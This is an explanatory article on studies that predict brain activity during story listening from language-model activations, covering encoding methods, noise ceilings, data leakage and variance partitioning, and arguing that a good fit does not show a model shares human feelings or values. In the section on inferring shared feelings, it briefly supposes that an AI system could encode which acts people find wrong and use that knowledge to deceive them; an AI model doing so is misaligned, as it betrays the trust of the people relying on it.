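# Language models as predictors of brain activity during social, emotional and moral processing

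## The studies and the inference drawn from them

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Since the late 2010s, neuroscientists have also given a person and a model the same words and tried to predict the person's brain activity from the numbers those words produce inside the model. The method began in research on how people understand speech and writing, and researchers have since extended it to brain responses to other people, emotion and moral wrongdoing. If a model predicts the brain's response to cruelty well, people might infer that its internal activity resembles that response, and therefore that the model must share something of the human attitude to cruelty. The accuracy of the prediction does not settle whether that inference is valid.

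### A story in the scanner

A series of these experiments used the same test material, *Where There's Smoke*, a ten-minute true story that Hixson told on stage for the storytelling organization The Moth. She describes jumping barefoot and crying from her boyfriend's car at a red light, then meeting a stranger on a dark suburban street who is also barefoot and crying. The two women smoke a pack of cigarettes, compare their lives, and end up at the stranger's cheap apartment, where a man sits with a small boy asleep in the crook of his arm. Hixson then walks home, telling herself how much better off she is with her own nice boyfriend. To follow the story, a listener has to guess the stranger's situation from her bare feet and tears, and notice that Hixson is fooling herself on the walk home. The story also involves fear and a man whom most listeners will judge harshly.

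LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, played the story to eight people in a brain scanner once in each of five sessions, along with 26 other Moth stories that each person heard once. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used scans of three people who had each heard about 20 hours of stories. They ran the transcripts through language models of up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and collected the models' internal activations word by word. They then fitted a regression to predict the response of each small piece of the brain from the activations, and tested it on stories not used in the fitting. Each listener heard one of these test stories ten times, so that averaging the responses could remove some of the noise. In *Retrieval-Based Brain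 Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026), a later analysis of three listeners to the same podcasts, the story played ten times is Hixson's.

Antonello and colleagues plotted predicted against measured responses at a few places in one listener's brain where the fit was good. Some of these are in auditory cortex and Broca's area, a frontal language region, as expected for a spoken story. Others are in the prefrontal cortex and the precuneus, a region on the brain's inner surface that neuroscientists associate with thinking about other people. In the precuneus, the predictions were close to the best any model could achieve with data that noisy.

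### What the scanner records and what the model supplies

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygenation. When neurons in some part of the brain work harder, oxygen-rich blood flows in. The resulting change in oxygenation, called the fMRI response, is slow. It arrives some seconds late and blurs together whatever happened within those seconds. The scanner gives a separate reading for each voxel, a small cube of tissue. In the recordings of LeBel and colleagues, a voxel measures 2.6 millimeters along each edge, and one brain contains more than 80,000 of them. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, put the number of neurons in a voxel at hundreds of thousands.

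The timing is just as coarse. The scanner takes one image every two seconds, during which a storyteller speaks about six words. Near the start of her story, Hixson says within a few seconds that she has no shoes on, is crying, has no wallet and has her cigarettes, and then the audience laughs, so no single image isolates the response to the crying.

The studies represent the model's side by embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to a word, sentence or passage at one of its layers, which are the successive stages of its computation. The simplest embeddings are static, with one fixed list for each word. LeBel and colleagues include a set with their recordings that gives every word 985 numbers, based on which words it appears near in English text. Hixson's opening words, "I reached over", therefore become a table of three rows and 985 columns. *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience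 of Language*, an overview of the field, explains that words with similar meanings have similar lists because they occur in similar contexts.

A static embedding gives a word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. The list for "light" is identical when Hixson asks the stranger for a light and when the stranger later says that her little boy is her light. In a language model, the numbers for a word also depend on the words before it, and they change from layer to layer. The 30-billion-parameter model that Antonello and colleagues used has 48 layers with 7,168 numbers at each. These numbers are unlabeled, and nobody designed any of them to represent fear or another person's intentions, so a regression can use them to predict brain activity and still leave the researcher unsure what information the prediction relied on.

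### Four sets of brain regions

The language network is a set of frontal and temporal regions, on the left side in most people, that respond when a person produces language or understands it by listening or reading. Lepori and colleagues use the standard method to locate it, finding the voxels that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words, and divide it into three frontal and two temporal regions.

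Theory of mind is the ability to attribute thoughts, beliefs and intentions to others. The theory-of-mind network responds when people do this. Its main parts are the temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet above and behind the ear; the precuneus; and the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Lepori and colleagues found a population of voxels tuned to sentences about people and their relationships. In five of their eight listeners, most of these voxels were at the left temporo-parietal junction, right beside the rear part of the language network, and a smaller number were inside the language network. The researchers did not run a task to locate each listener's own theory-of-mind regions, so they do not claim that the voxels belong to the theory-of-mind network.

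The lateral visual stream runs along the side of the brain, from the visual areas at the back to the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe. It responds to moving bodies and to people interacting. Studies of this stream normally show participants a picture or film and give the model a description of it. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, participants looked at photographs of natural scenes, and the language model received only the captions. The caption embeddings predicted responses across higher visual areas, including the lateral stream.

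Neuroscientists tie emotion to the amygdala, a small almond-shaped structure deep in the temporal lobe; the insula, a sheet of cortex hidden in the fold between the frontal and temporal lobes; and, again, the medial prefrontal cortex. The link is loose, since all three also respond in plenty of situations that nobody would call emotional. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex is particularly hard to interpret because the region is also tied to working out what other people are thinking. *Decoding Neural Emotion Patterns through Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) cites earlier work in which embeddings of emotional stories matched brain activity especially well in medial prefrontal and temporal regions. That match could reflect the emotion in the stories, or equally the effort of working out what the characters have in mind, and the location alone does not show which.

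### From a prediction to a shared feeling

Between a successful prediction and a claim about what a model feels or values lie four steps:

1. Features of the model predict activity in some brain region while people take in a stimulus.
2. The prediction rests on the social, emotional or moral content of the stimulus.
3. The region is carrying out a social, emotional or moral process at that moment.
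4. The model therefore carries out the same process, or shares the feeling or the value.

Each step needs its own evidence. Suppose a model predicts activity in the precuneus very well while someone listens to Hixson. The prediction might rest on her vocabulary or the pace of her speech, and not at all on the stranger's distress. Even if it does rest on the distress, the precuneus may be involved in something else, such as picturing the street. And even if the precuneus is processing the stranger's state of mind, a model could fully represent who is afraid of whom without fearing anyone, because representing a value is different from holding it, which means choosing and acting by it even when that means giving something up. The following sections examine the steps in roughly this order.

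Antonello and colleagues stop well short of the last step. They write about similar representations, and they hope to learn about the brain. Other researchers focus on the model. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained several models further on brain recordings from people who were judging moral scenarios, but this did not bring the models significantly closer to the brain data. They still think the aim is worth pursuing because greater similarity "might be important for the AI alignment problem", the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on something close to the fourth step, since a system could encode which acts people find wrong and use that knowledge to deceive them.

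### Three readings of a good fit

Researchers disagree long before anyone reaches feelings or values, over what a good fit shows in the first place.

On the most generous reading, a language model's success in predicting brain activity shows that the model and the brain share processing. Antonello and colleagues put this strongly, writing that a model that accurately predicts brain responses to a range of new stimuli "must use similar representations to the brain". Much of the support comes from comparisons between kinds of embedding. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* reports on recordings from electrodes, which follow neural activity far faster than fMRI does. Embeddings from the language model GPT-2, which take context into account, gave significant predictions at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 where static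 embeddings had failed. Context matters to both the brain and the model, which the paper's title describes as sharing computational principles. One argument for expecting such a result is that any system under enough pressure to do a complex human task well will arrive at similar internal representations.

In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned three language models into "experts" in six domains, one of them social, either by an instruction at the start of the input or by further training on text from the domain. They then tested whether each expert predicted the matching brain regions better than the other five experts did. The matching experts ranked above chance in all eighteen combinations of model, intervention and data set, and significantly so in twelve. Sham experts, such as a model instructed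 to specialize in the anatomy of zebra stripes, gave no comparable result. The instruction worked about as well as further training, even though it doesn't change the model's weights. Sourati and colleagues infer that a model trained only on text already has representations suited to these brain systems, and that the instruction makes them more prominent.

The inference is plausible, though the effects are small. Pooled over all participants, the matching expert's advantage within its own region was about 0.0006 to 0.0014 in correlation, and accuracy over the whole brain hardly changed. For one of the three models, a bare list of domain words did at least as well as the instruction on both sets of story recordings. The "social" regions come from an automated survey of which voxels published studies report when they use certain terms, so the experiment relies on the third step of the chain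 without testing it.

Many researchers draw a weaker conclusion from a fit, that the model and the brain share information. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) argues that successful prediction shows that a linear formula can extract information relevant to the brain from the model's activations, but not which of the thousands of mixed features supply it. Nor does a fit show how either system acquired the information or what it does with it. Careful notes on Hixson's story, recording who is present at each moment and how she feels, would probably predict a good deal of a listener's brain activity, although notes have no theory of mind. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) similarly distinguishes the success of prediction, which holds across listeners to Mandarin,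 English and French, from the proposed explanations for it, which hold up less well. Lepori and colleagues report a standing complaint that such studies relate one black box to another. To address it, they break the model's activations into features that a person can interpret, and they found that broad, general features best predicted the language network. They take this as a sign of partial overlap in how brains and models organize language, which is a stronger claim than shared information alone.

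A language model's fit to brain data may also partly reflect how researchers tested it. Schrimpf and colleagues had found that GPT2-XL accounted for all the explainable variation in one set of fMRI recordings of people reading short passages. They had tested their predictions on sentences from the same passages that they had used for fitting. Brain activity drifts slowly, so neighboring sentences get similar responses whatever they are about. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the data with a predictor that encoded only this closeness in time. It beat GPT2-XL, and in the two experiments it accounted for about 82 and 63 percent of what GPT2-XL had explained. Under a fairer test, sentence length, sentence position and static word embeddings largely explained the model's success, with word sense and sentence structure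 adding a small amount.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, tested 146 comparisons between models and brain recordings against a set of controls, including random features and text in scrambled order, and none survived. This single-author preprint deserves less weight than these totals suggest. The main data are electrode and magnetic recordings, not fMRI. In one of the three main data sets, even one person's brain recordings, used in place of the model's predictions, failed to reproduce the pattern found in another person's, so a model's failure there means little. Jia says that the result is not a general verdict on language models.

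The objection about neighboring sentences does not apply to the listeners who heard Hixson, because Antonello and colleagues tested on whole stories left out of the fitting. A milder form of the objection remains. Feghhi and colleagues point out that the fMRI signal rises at the start of a story for reasons unrelated to its content, and that a model that tracks position in the text could predict the rise. Antonello and colleagues cut an extra 80 seconds from their test recordings because of an artifact in the signal. The information reading looks like the safest of the three for these story experiments, while the most skeptical reading is better supported for the short passages. For any new result, the choice among the three depends first on how the researchers fitted and scored the regression.

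## How an encoding model turns text into a predicted brain response

In an encoding model, a feature extractor turns the words a person heard or read into numbers, and a linear formula turns those numbers into a predicted brain response. In most language studies, the extractor is a pretrained language model that researchers leave unchanged. They fit only the formula to the brain data, separately for each voxel in each person, so one experiment yields tens of thousands of formulas that share the same input.

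### From a transcript to a table of features

Building an encoding model starts with a transcript that gives the time of each word. For the recordings that include Hixson's story, LeBel and colleagues transcribed the audio by hand, aligned the words with the sound using software, and checked the alignment by hand. Researchers then run the transcript through the language model and save one layer's activations as a table, with a row for each word and a column for each number in the layer. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, played an audiobook of *The Little Prince* to 51 people in a scanner. The book has 15,435 words and each layer of their models had 768 numbers, so the table for one layer has 15,435 rows and 768 columns.

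The recordings have far fewer rows, because the scanner takes one image every two seconds. LeBel and colleagues therefore resample the table. They place each word's numbers at the word's midpoint in time, smooth the result with a filter that removes changes too fast for the scanner to follow, and take the value of the smoothed curve at the moment of each image. This assumes that the brain's response to a stretch of speech is the sum of its responses to the single words. A window with eight quick words usually gets larger totals than one with three slow words, so the table reflects the speaker's pace as well as the meaning.

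The blood response also lags several seconds behind the words. Pasquiou and colleagues blurred every column with a standard curve for the blood response, which assumes the same lag in every voxel. Hari, Binhuraib and colleagues (2026), in *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension*, used the other common method, adding delayed copies of the table, with delays spanning five images, or ten seconds. The regression gives each copy its own weights, so the timing can differ across the brain.

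The delayed copies make the table very wide. Five copies of the 985-number static embeddings give 4,925 columns, and five of a layer with 7,168 numbers would give 35,840. Hari and colleagues fitted their formulas on 22 stories lasting about 260 minutes, or roughly 7,800 images.

### Ridge regression and the score

When a table has more columns than rows, many different sets of weights reproduce the training responses perfectly, noise included, and most of them predict new responses badly. Ridge regression deals with this by penalizing large weights. For a voxel *v*, it chooses the weights β that minimize

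$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(y_t^{v}-\beta^{\top}x_t\right)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

Here *y* is the voxel's response in image *t*, *x* is the row of features for that image, and *n* is the number of images. The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a penalty λ. When λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, a weight stays large only if it reduces the error substantially, and when λ is very large, all the weights shrink toward zero and the prediction approaches the voxel's average. When several features are correlated, the penalty spreads the weight among them, which is one reason the weight on any single feature is hard to interpret.

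Researchers choose λ by testing several values on data they use neither for fitting nor for the final test. Pasquiou and colleagues had nine scanning runs of about ten minutes each. They fitted the model on seven runs, used one to choose among ten values of λ between 10 and 100,000, and tested on the remaining one. They repeated this nine times and averaged the results.

To test the model, the fixed weights are multiplied by the features of a story not used in training, which gives a predicted time course for the voxel. The usual score is the Pearson correlation, *r*, between the predicted and measured time courses. It equals 1 when the two curves rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The size of the swings doesn't affect *r*, so a prediction with exactly the right shape but a tenth of the real signal's amplitude still scores 1. Feghhi and colleagues preferred the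 out-of-sample *R*², which does depend on size. It is the share of the squared error that the model removes compared with always guessing the training average, and it is negative when the model does worse than that guess.

Hari and colleagues used the recordings of LeBel and colleagues and kept Hixson's story for the test. They predicted 100 components per listener instead of single voxels. Each component is a spatial pattern of tissue whose activity varies together. The average correlation over all components ranged from 0.09 to 0.20 across listeners. It reached about 0.59 for the components that matched the auditory network, 0.52 for the language network and 0.18 for the visual network, which plays little part in listening to a podcast. Correlations for single voxels in the same networks were far lower.

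### The noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.20 between predicted and recorded responses can be better than it looks, because noise limits how high the correlation can go. Every recording contains effects of heartbeat, small head movements, lapses of attention and scanner fluctuations, which no feature of a story predicts. To estimate how much of the signal is noise, researchers present the same stimulus several times and measure how well the responses agree. The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect prediction of the repeatable part of the response would reach.

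Suppose a voxel's ceiling is a correlation of 0.40 and the model reaches 0.20. The model's correlation is half the ceiling, and many papers report this ratio, 0.5, as the brain score. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance, so the model accounts for 4 percent of the voxel's total variance. A perfect model would account for 16 percent, so the language model accounts for a quarter of the explainable variance. An abstract could truthfully report any of these figures, but they would leave readers with quite different impressions.

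Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, divided correlations by a ceiling of 0.32 and reported a best score of 0.65. His description of the procedure implies that this score is the result of the division. If so, the raw correlation was about 0.21, and the model accounted for roughly 4 percent of the total variance.

The ceiling depends on how researchers estimate it. Lepori and colleagues played each of 200 sentences three times to the same person and kept only the voxels that responded reliably. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) estimates its ceiling from agreement between different people, so anything peculiar to one listener counts as noise. A stricter estimate lowers the ceiling, which raises the normalized score even though the model is the same. For example, a raw score of 0.20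 is half of a ceiling of 0.40 but four-fifths of a ceiling of 0.25. A response can also be repeatable without being interesting. If a voxel's signal rises at the start of every story, it will do so on each hearing, and a model that tracks only that rise may come close to the ceiling in that voxel.

### Representational similarity analysis

The main alternative to regression involves no fitting. If a person read 243 sentences in the scanner, the researcher computes how different the response patterns across a region's voxels are for each pair of sentences, for instance as one minus their correlation. This gives a 243-by-243 dissimilarity matrix, which contains 29,403 distinct pairs. The researcher builds a second matrix in the same way from the model's embeddings of the sentences and correlates the two. The correlation is high if sentences that evoke similar brain patterns also have similar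 embeddings. The region and the embedding can differ in size, for example 500 voxels and 7,168 numbers, because the method compares only the two sets of distances. *TopoLM* (2024) reports scores of this kind for a language model on some of the same brain recordings that researchers use for regression.

The method fits no weights, so it can't overfit the way regression can, but it loses the connection between particular features and particular voxels. Suppose 50 of the 7,168 numbers distinguish frightened speakers from calm ones, and a brain region tracks only this difference. A regression can weight those 50 heavily, but in the dissimilarity matrix the other 7,118 will probably dominate the distances, and the match may disappear. The analysis also doesn't show which voxels respond, or whether they respond more or less to a given kind of sentence, and it doesn't predict the response to a new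 sentence. Confounds remain, since two sentences may look alike in both the brain and the model only because they are equally long.

### Leaks between training and test data

Much of the argument over inflated scores concerns which data researchers hold out for testing. In the Pereira and colleagues data set, which Schrimpf and colleagues used for the claim that GPT2-XL explains all the explainable variance, people read short passages one sentence at a time, with a new sentence starting every eight seconds. A shuffled split assigns sentences to the training or test set at random, so three sentences of a passage may be in the training set and the fourth in the test set. If a voxel's signal happened to be high during that half minute, the encoding model learns to predict a high value from the embeddings of the three training sentences. The fourth sentence has a similar embedding because it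 shares their topic and context, so the model predicts a high value for it too. The prediction is right, but it may have nothing to do with how the brain processes the sentence. A contiguous split prevents this by holding out whole passages or stories.

Feghhi and colleagues beat GPT2-XL on the passage data with a predictor that contains no words. It gives each passage its own set of columns, in which nearby sentences have similar values and sentences from other passages have zeros. On recordings from people listening to stories, again with shuffled splits, its *R*² was more than 100 times that of GPT2-XL. Shuffling would also have reversed conclusions about which layers of GPT2-XL most resemble the brain. The early and late layers predicted the passage data best with shuffled splits, but the middle layers did with contiguous splits. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93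 and −0.76 in the two passage experiments.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis by the same group, covers 45 models and three data sets: the passages, the stories, and electrode recordings of people reading single sentences. With contiguous splits, the wordless predictor must score exactly zero, because the columns for a held-out passage contain only zeros during fitting. GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed above zero. Several well-known findings of Schrimpf and colleagues did not hold. Models that read from left to right, as GPT models do, no longer consistently beat models that use the text on both sides of a word. Once Hadidi and colleagues excluded the static embeddings, models that were better at predicting the next word no longer predicted the brain response better. Static embeddings still scored lower than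 every model that takes context into account.

The reviewer in *Open reviews* (2025) called the preprint "unequivocally correct" about certain methodological missteps but expected it to be controversial. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that sentences in the same passage are similar in content as well as close in time, so some of what the wordless predictor captures is probably a response to language. These data can't separate the effects of content and timing. Hadidi and colleagues also reviewed 28 encoding studies that used other data sets and found shuffled splits in just one. Of the eight studies they identified that did shuffle, only one said so clearly. They think researchers should retest some findings, including a report that instruction tuning, or further training to follow instructions, raises a model's brain score.

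Experimenters can also reduce the leak before fitting the model. In a data set that *TopoLM* describes, five people read 1,000 unrelated six-word sentences in random order, so consecutive sentences share no topic. LeBel and colleagues subtract slow drifts from each voxel's signal, using a 120-second window.

### Sentence length, position and the choice of layer

Holding out whole passages prevents leakage between training and test data, but a model can still predict brain responses well because it captures simple features of the text. Feghhi and colleagues added simple predictors to the regression one group at a time and measured how much of the variance explained by GPT2-XL these predictors could also explain. They gave the small groups of features their own penalty, because a regression with a single λ for all features tends to underweight a feature such as sentence length, which is one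 column among thousands.

| Features in the regression | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance, 384 sentences | Same, 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

GPT2-XL alone had an average *R*² of only about 0.03 in the first experiment and 0.04 in the second. In the second, a combination of position, length and static embeddings did slightly better than GPT2-XL. In the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence accounted for about 82 percent of the variance GPT2-XL explained. In the story recordings, GPT2-XL did no better than chance once the train-test split was contiguous.

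In the electrode data, however, activity at many sites rises from word to word as a person puts the meaning of the sentence together, so removing everything that correlates with word position may also remove part of the process under study. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their few participants and small samples could put large models at a disadvantage. Their conclusions concern three data sets, and people who listen to engaging stories for many hours may well give a different result. Studies with larger samples and longer narratives often find that models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better.

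Lepori and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer and better data. Surprisal measures how improbable a word is given the words before it. In the voxels that respond most to sentences that are hard to process, a sentence's average surprisal predicted the response as well as the model's full set of features did. In voxels that respond more strongly to abstract or to concrete meanings, the full set predicted the response much better than surprisal alone.

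Layer choice is a less obvious source of inflated scores. GPT2-XL has 48 layers, and researchers often report the one that scores best. If all 48 were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the best would score about 2.2 standard errors above the true value by chance. Neighboring layers are much alike, so the real gain is smaller, but it still raises the model's score. Schrimpf and colleagues chose the layer on the test data. Hadidi and colleagues did the same to keep the comparison fair, gave their simple predictors an equal number of settings to choose from, and found that choosing on separate data hardly changed the results. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) instead used the mean over all twelve layers, a summary fixed in advance.

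The way researchers reduce a sentence to one row of numbers can matter even more. When Hadidi and colleagues used the activations at the last word, the GPT-type models significantly beat the two-directional models in 51 percent of the comparisons on the passage data. When they averaged or summed over all the words, the figure fell below 10 percent. *LITcoder* (2025) introduces an open library that standardizes these steps, and its developers cite inflated scores as one reason for building it. Hari and colleagues used the library to fit their encoding models.

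### A wider reanalysis and a reply

Fodor (2025), in *How well do language models describe the brain?*, presented a reanalysis of six fMRI data sets that helps show how far the problems extend beyond Schrimpf's three. *How Large Language Models Align with the Brain*, by Fodor and Suzuki, gives the results. The data come from 74 people who read sentences, read stories or listened to stories. Fodor and Suzuki analysed all six data sets in the same way, using both regression and representational similarity analysis. The correlations between model and brain were positive in every data set. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, usually did better than simple word embeddings, but the difference was modest and unrelated to a model's size or complexity. Fodor and Suzuki suggest that earlier reports of larger differences between models may come from choices of method.

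This gives reason to doubt rankings of models by brain score, but it somewhat strengthens the basic finding that text features predict brain activity. A study that claims a model is closer to the brain because it is larger or better at some task now needs to show that the difference in brain score remains when the pipeline changes.

Parra defends the earlier results more directly. He compared 19 language models with three networks that had the same kind of architecture and the same fill-in-the-blank training but had learned from proteins. The protein networks did not fit the brain data. The language models still fit it after he compressed it to 50 dimensions, which is evidence against the worry that a regression with so many numbers will fit anything. Removing the word-order information that the language models receive lowered their scores by up to 0.4.

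The protein result rules out the possibility that any network of this design would fit the brain equally well. It does not rule out the claim of Feghhi and colleagues that sentence length, sentence position and static word embeddings together account for most of the fit, because a protein network has learned no word meanings and so misses whatever static embeddings contribute. Testing that claim requires a control that keeps length, position and word meaning and removes everything else, which is roughly what their combination of simple predictors does. The drop in fit after removing word order is also ambiguous, because a model without position information can no longer track position signals in the brain. In the 243-sentence passage experiment, which Parra also worked on, position and length alone accounted for 61 percent of what GPT2-XL explained.

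### What a linear readout picks up

Untrained networks show the limits of the method most clearly. Schrimpf and colleagues had found that language models with random weights predict brain activity surprisingly well, and took this as a sign that the transformer design itself is brain-like. Pasquiou and colleagues confirmed that untrained models beat chance, but their best untrained networks did no better than a table that gave each word a fixed list of random numbers. Both had an average correlation of about 0.06 in the most responsive quarter of the voxels. Random numbers can predict brain activity because the brain responds somewhat similarly each time a word recurs, and a fixed random list is enough to identify the word. Training did improve the networks' scores.

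In the passage data, Feghhi and colleagues traced the success of untrained GPT2-XL to sentence length and position, which accounted for 98 percent of what the model explained in one experiment and all of it in the other. They also worked out how length gets into an untrained network's activations. A function in the first layer turns inputs centered on zero into outputs with a positive average, so each word adds a small positive amount. When the activations are summed over a sentence, the total grows with the number of words, and a regression can recover the length from it.

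Ridge regression will use any information that a weighted sum of the features can express, whatever role that information has inside the language model, because the weights are fitted to the brain data. The score will also miss any information that the model stores in a form no weighted sum can recover.

Language is so redundant that features also carry information about things they do not describe. Some researchers had found that a model's embedding of a word predicts brain activity before the person hears the word, and took this as evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. *Language Models*, a commentary in the journal *eLife*, reports that Schönmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with systems known not to encode future words. They found the same apparent sign of prediction, because the words a person has just heard carry a good deal of information about the next one.

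A language model's activations will very probably distinguish the frightened passages of Hixson's story from the relieved ones, since people write about fear and relief in different words. If a voxel's response rises and falls with her fear, a regression can use that difference to predict it. The score would be the same whether the model used the difference to continue the story or had it in its activations but didn't use it, as with sentence length in untrained GPT2-XL. To find out which, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes.

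## Separating social and emotional content from general meaning

A language model's embedding of Hixson's meeting with the stranger contains information about the dark street, the presence of a second person, the tears and the difficulty of the sentences. Any of these could contribute to a prediction of brain activity, so researchers have to separate them to find out whether the prediction depends on the stranger's distress.

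Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, measured how strongly such properties correlate in Moth stories. Their representation, SCRIBE, has four language models score each content word, in its context, on 65 named properties, such as Human, Speech, Fearful and Landmark. After they summed the scores within each two-second image, Speech and Human correlated at 0.84, and Unpleasant, Angry, Harm and Fearful formed a cluster. Some of the overlap comes from the speaker's pace, since an image with many words gets a high total on every property. The average correlation between two properties was 0.08 across single words and 0.22 across images.

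### Variance partitioning

Variance partitioning measures how much of a voxel's response one set of features predicts and a competing set does not. Researchers fit one encoding model on the first set, one on the second and one on both together, then compare the three scores on held-out data. Let S stand for general semantic features, E for emotion features, and *R*² for the share of the variance that a model explains. Then

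$$U_E=R^2_{S+E}-R^2_S,\qquad U_S=R^2_{S+E}-R^2_E,\qquad C=R^2_S+R^2_E-R^2_{S+E}$$

Here *U* is the unique variance of each set, and *C* is the shared variance, which either set can predict without the other.

Suppose that an embedding explains 10 percent of a voxel's variance, ratings of emotion explain 6 percent, and the two together explain 11 percent. Adding the ratings to the embedding raises the explained variance by 1 point, which is emotion's unique share. Adding the embedding to the ratings raises it by 5 points, which is the unique share of general meaning. The remaining 5 points are shared. A researcher who fitted only the ratings would report that emotion explains 6 percent of the variance, although general meaning could account for 5 of those 6 points.

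De Heer, Huth and colleagues (2017), in *The Hierarchical Cortical Organization of Human Speech Processing*, applied the method to seven people, including two of the researchers, who listened to over two hours of Moth stories. The study compared three sets of features: the frequencies in the sound, the mouth movements that produce each speech sound, and the meanings of the words. This required seven models, one for every combination, and divided the explained variance into seven parts. Outside the auditory cortex, word meaning also accounted for most of what the sound and mouth-movement features predicted. A good fit with mouth movements is therefore weak evidence that those regions represent speech sounds, and the same caution applies to a good fit with emotion ratings.

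On held-out data, estimated shares of variance can be negative, which is impossible for a true share. This can happen when a joint model with many extra features overfits and predicts a new story worse than a smaller model does. De Heer and colleagues made the smallest changes to the seven scores that left no share below zero. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) sets negative *R*² values to zero. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* replaces negative correlations with zero before squaring them, because squaring would otherwise count a prediction in the wrong direction as explained variance. These choices can determine whether a region appears on the map when its unique share is 1 percent or less.

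The variance that only one set of features explains can also come from something left out of the model. De Heer and colleagues worried that attention or arousal might vary with a story's content. They reasoned that such a general effect would give the whole auditory cortex the same apparent preference for certain meanings, so they checked how much the preferences varied from voxel to voxel. The problem is worse for emotion, because arousal is part of many emotions. A tense passage may also change a listener's pulse and breathing, which directly affect the blood signal.

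### What the baseline already contains

How much brain activity emotion uniquely explains depends on which other features are in the comparison. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* uses a baseline of sound features and word rate. The features it tests, which record how much each word contributed to a language model's next-word predictions, predicted brain activity beyond that baseline. This shows that they carry more than sound and pace, but leaves open whether they add anything to word meaning. Emotion ratings would probably also improve on this baseline, as would most descriptions of what a story is about. Improving on a good embedding would be much harder, because it already contains most of what the ratings record.

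Kolling and Toneva fitted models to brain recordings of seven people listening to nine stories and tested them on a tenth. Averaged over the reliable voxels of the whole brain, activations from the language model LLaMA2-7B explained 3.9 percent of the variance and the 65 SCRIBE properties explained 2.8 percent. LLaMA2-7B could account for 98 percent of what SCRIBE explained. SCRIBE's unique share was about 0.07 percent of the variance, although it was above zero in all seven listeners. Because the 65 properties include social and emotional ones, a study that asked what fear or social content adds to LLaMA2-7B in these recordings would have found almost nothing, regardless of how the brain processes fear.

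Kolling and Toneva had expected abstract properties to keep a larger unique share than concrete ones. Their ten most abstract properties include Pleasant, Unpleasant and Fearful, and their ten most concrete include Human, Face and Body. The concrete properties shared more variance with the language model in the whole brain and in most language regions, but the abstract ones did not have a significantly larger unique share anywhere. With only seven listeners, the test could easily have missed a small difference.

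A unique share near zero can mean that the voxel follows fear, which both the embedding and the ratings describe, or that it follows the places and people that accompany fear in these stories. The shared variance can be the same in both cases, so partitioning the same recordings again cannot distinguish them. Removing one property at a time does not help much. When Kolling and Toneva did this, the largest drop in shared variance was about 3 percent, because correlated properties made up for the missing one. Removing the twenty most influential properties together cut it by 27 percent, while their separate effects added up to only 17 percent.

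Measurement error can bias the result in either direction. The SCRIBE scores reached 75 to 81 percent of the best possible agreement with the judgments of 921 people, which is good but leaves room for error. If an embedding captures the fear in a passage more reliably than the ratings do, nearly all of the predictive power will be attributed to the embedding, even in a voxel that responds only to fear. A poor baseline has the opposite effect, because the ratings then capture information about the topic that the baseline missed, which inflates fear's unique contribution. Two of SCRIBE's four language-model annotators also belong to the same family as LLaMA2-7B, so some of the overlap might reflect tendencies these models share, though the comparison with human judgments makes this less likely to be the main explanation.

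### Removing one set of features first

Another approach is to remove general meaning from the data before looking for emotion. This can be done by *residualizing*, which means predicting one variable from another and keeping only the errors. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) removes everything a competing representation can predict from both the brain responses and the features of interest. It then uses a second regression to predict what remains of the responses from what remains of the features.

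In the example above, removing general meaning from the response would leave 90 percent of the variance, and the emotion ratings could predict about one point of that. Emotion now scores 1.1 percent because the total is smaller, but the score reflects the same information as in variance partitioning. The order matters if the researcher then ranks the two sets, and the data do not favor either order. Crediting general meaning first gives it 10 percent, including all the shared variance, and leaves 1 percent for emotion. Crediting emotion first gives it 6 percent and leaves 5 for meaning.

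Researchers may fail to remove all of the general meaning. *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (2025) points out that brain recordings are noisier than a model's activations, which makes it harder to estimate what to remove from the recordings. If some general meaning stays in both the responses and the ratings, a regression may show an effect of emotion that is due to general meaning. The remaining variation in the ratings is also hard to interpret. It may include the emotional effects a study needs, as when a calm sentence frightens listeners because of what came before, but it will also include the raters' mistakes.

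### A separate penalty for each set

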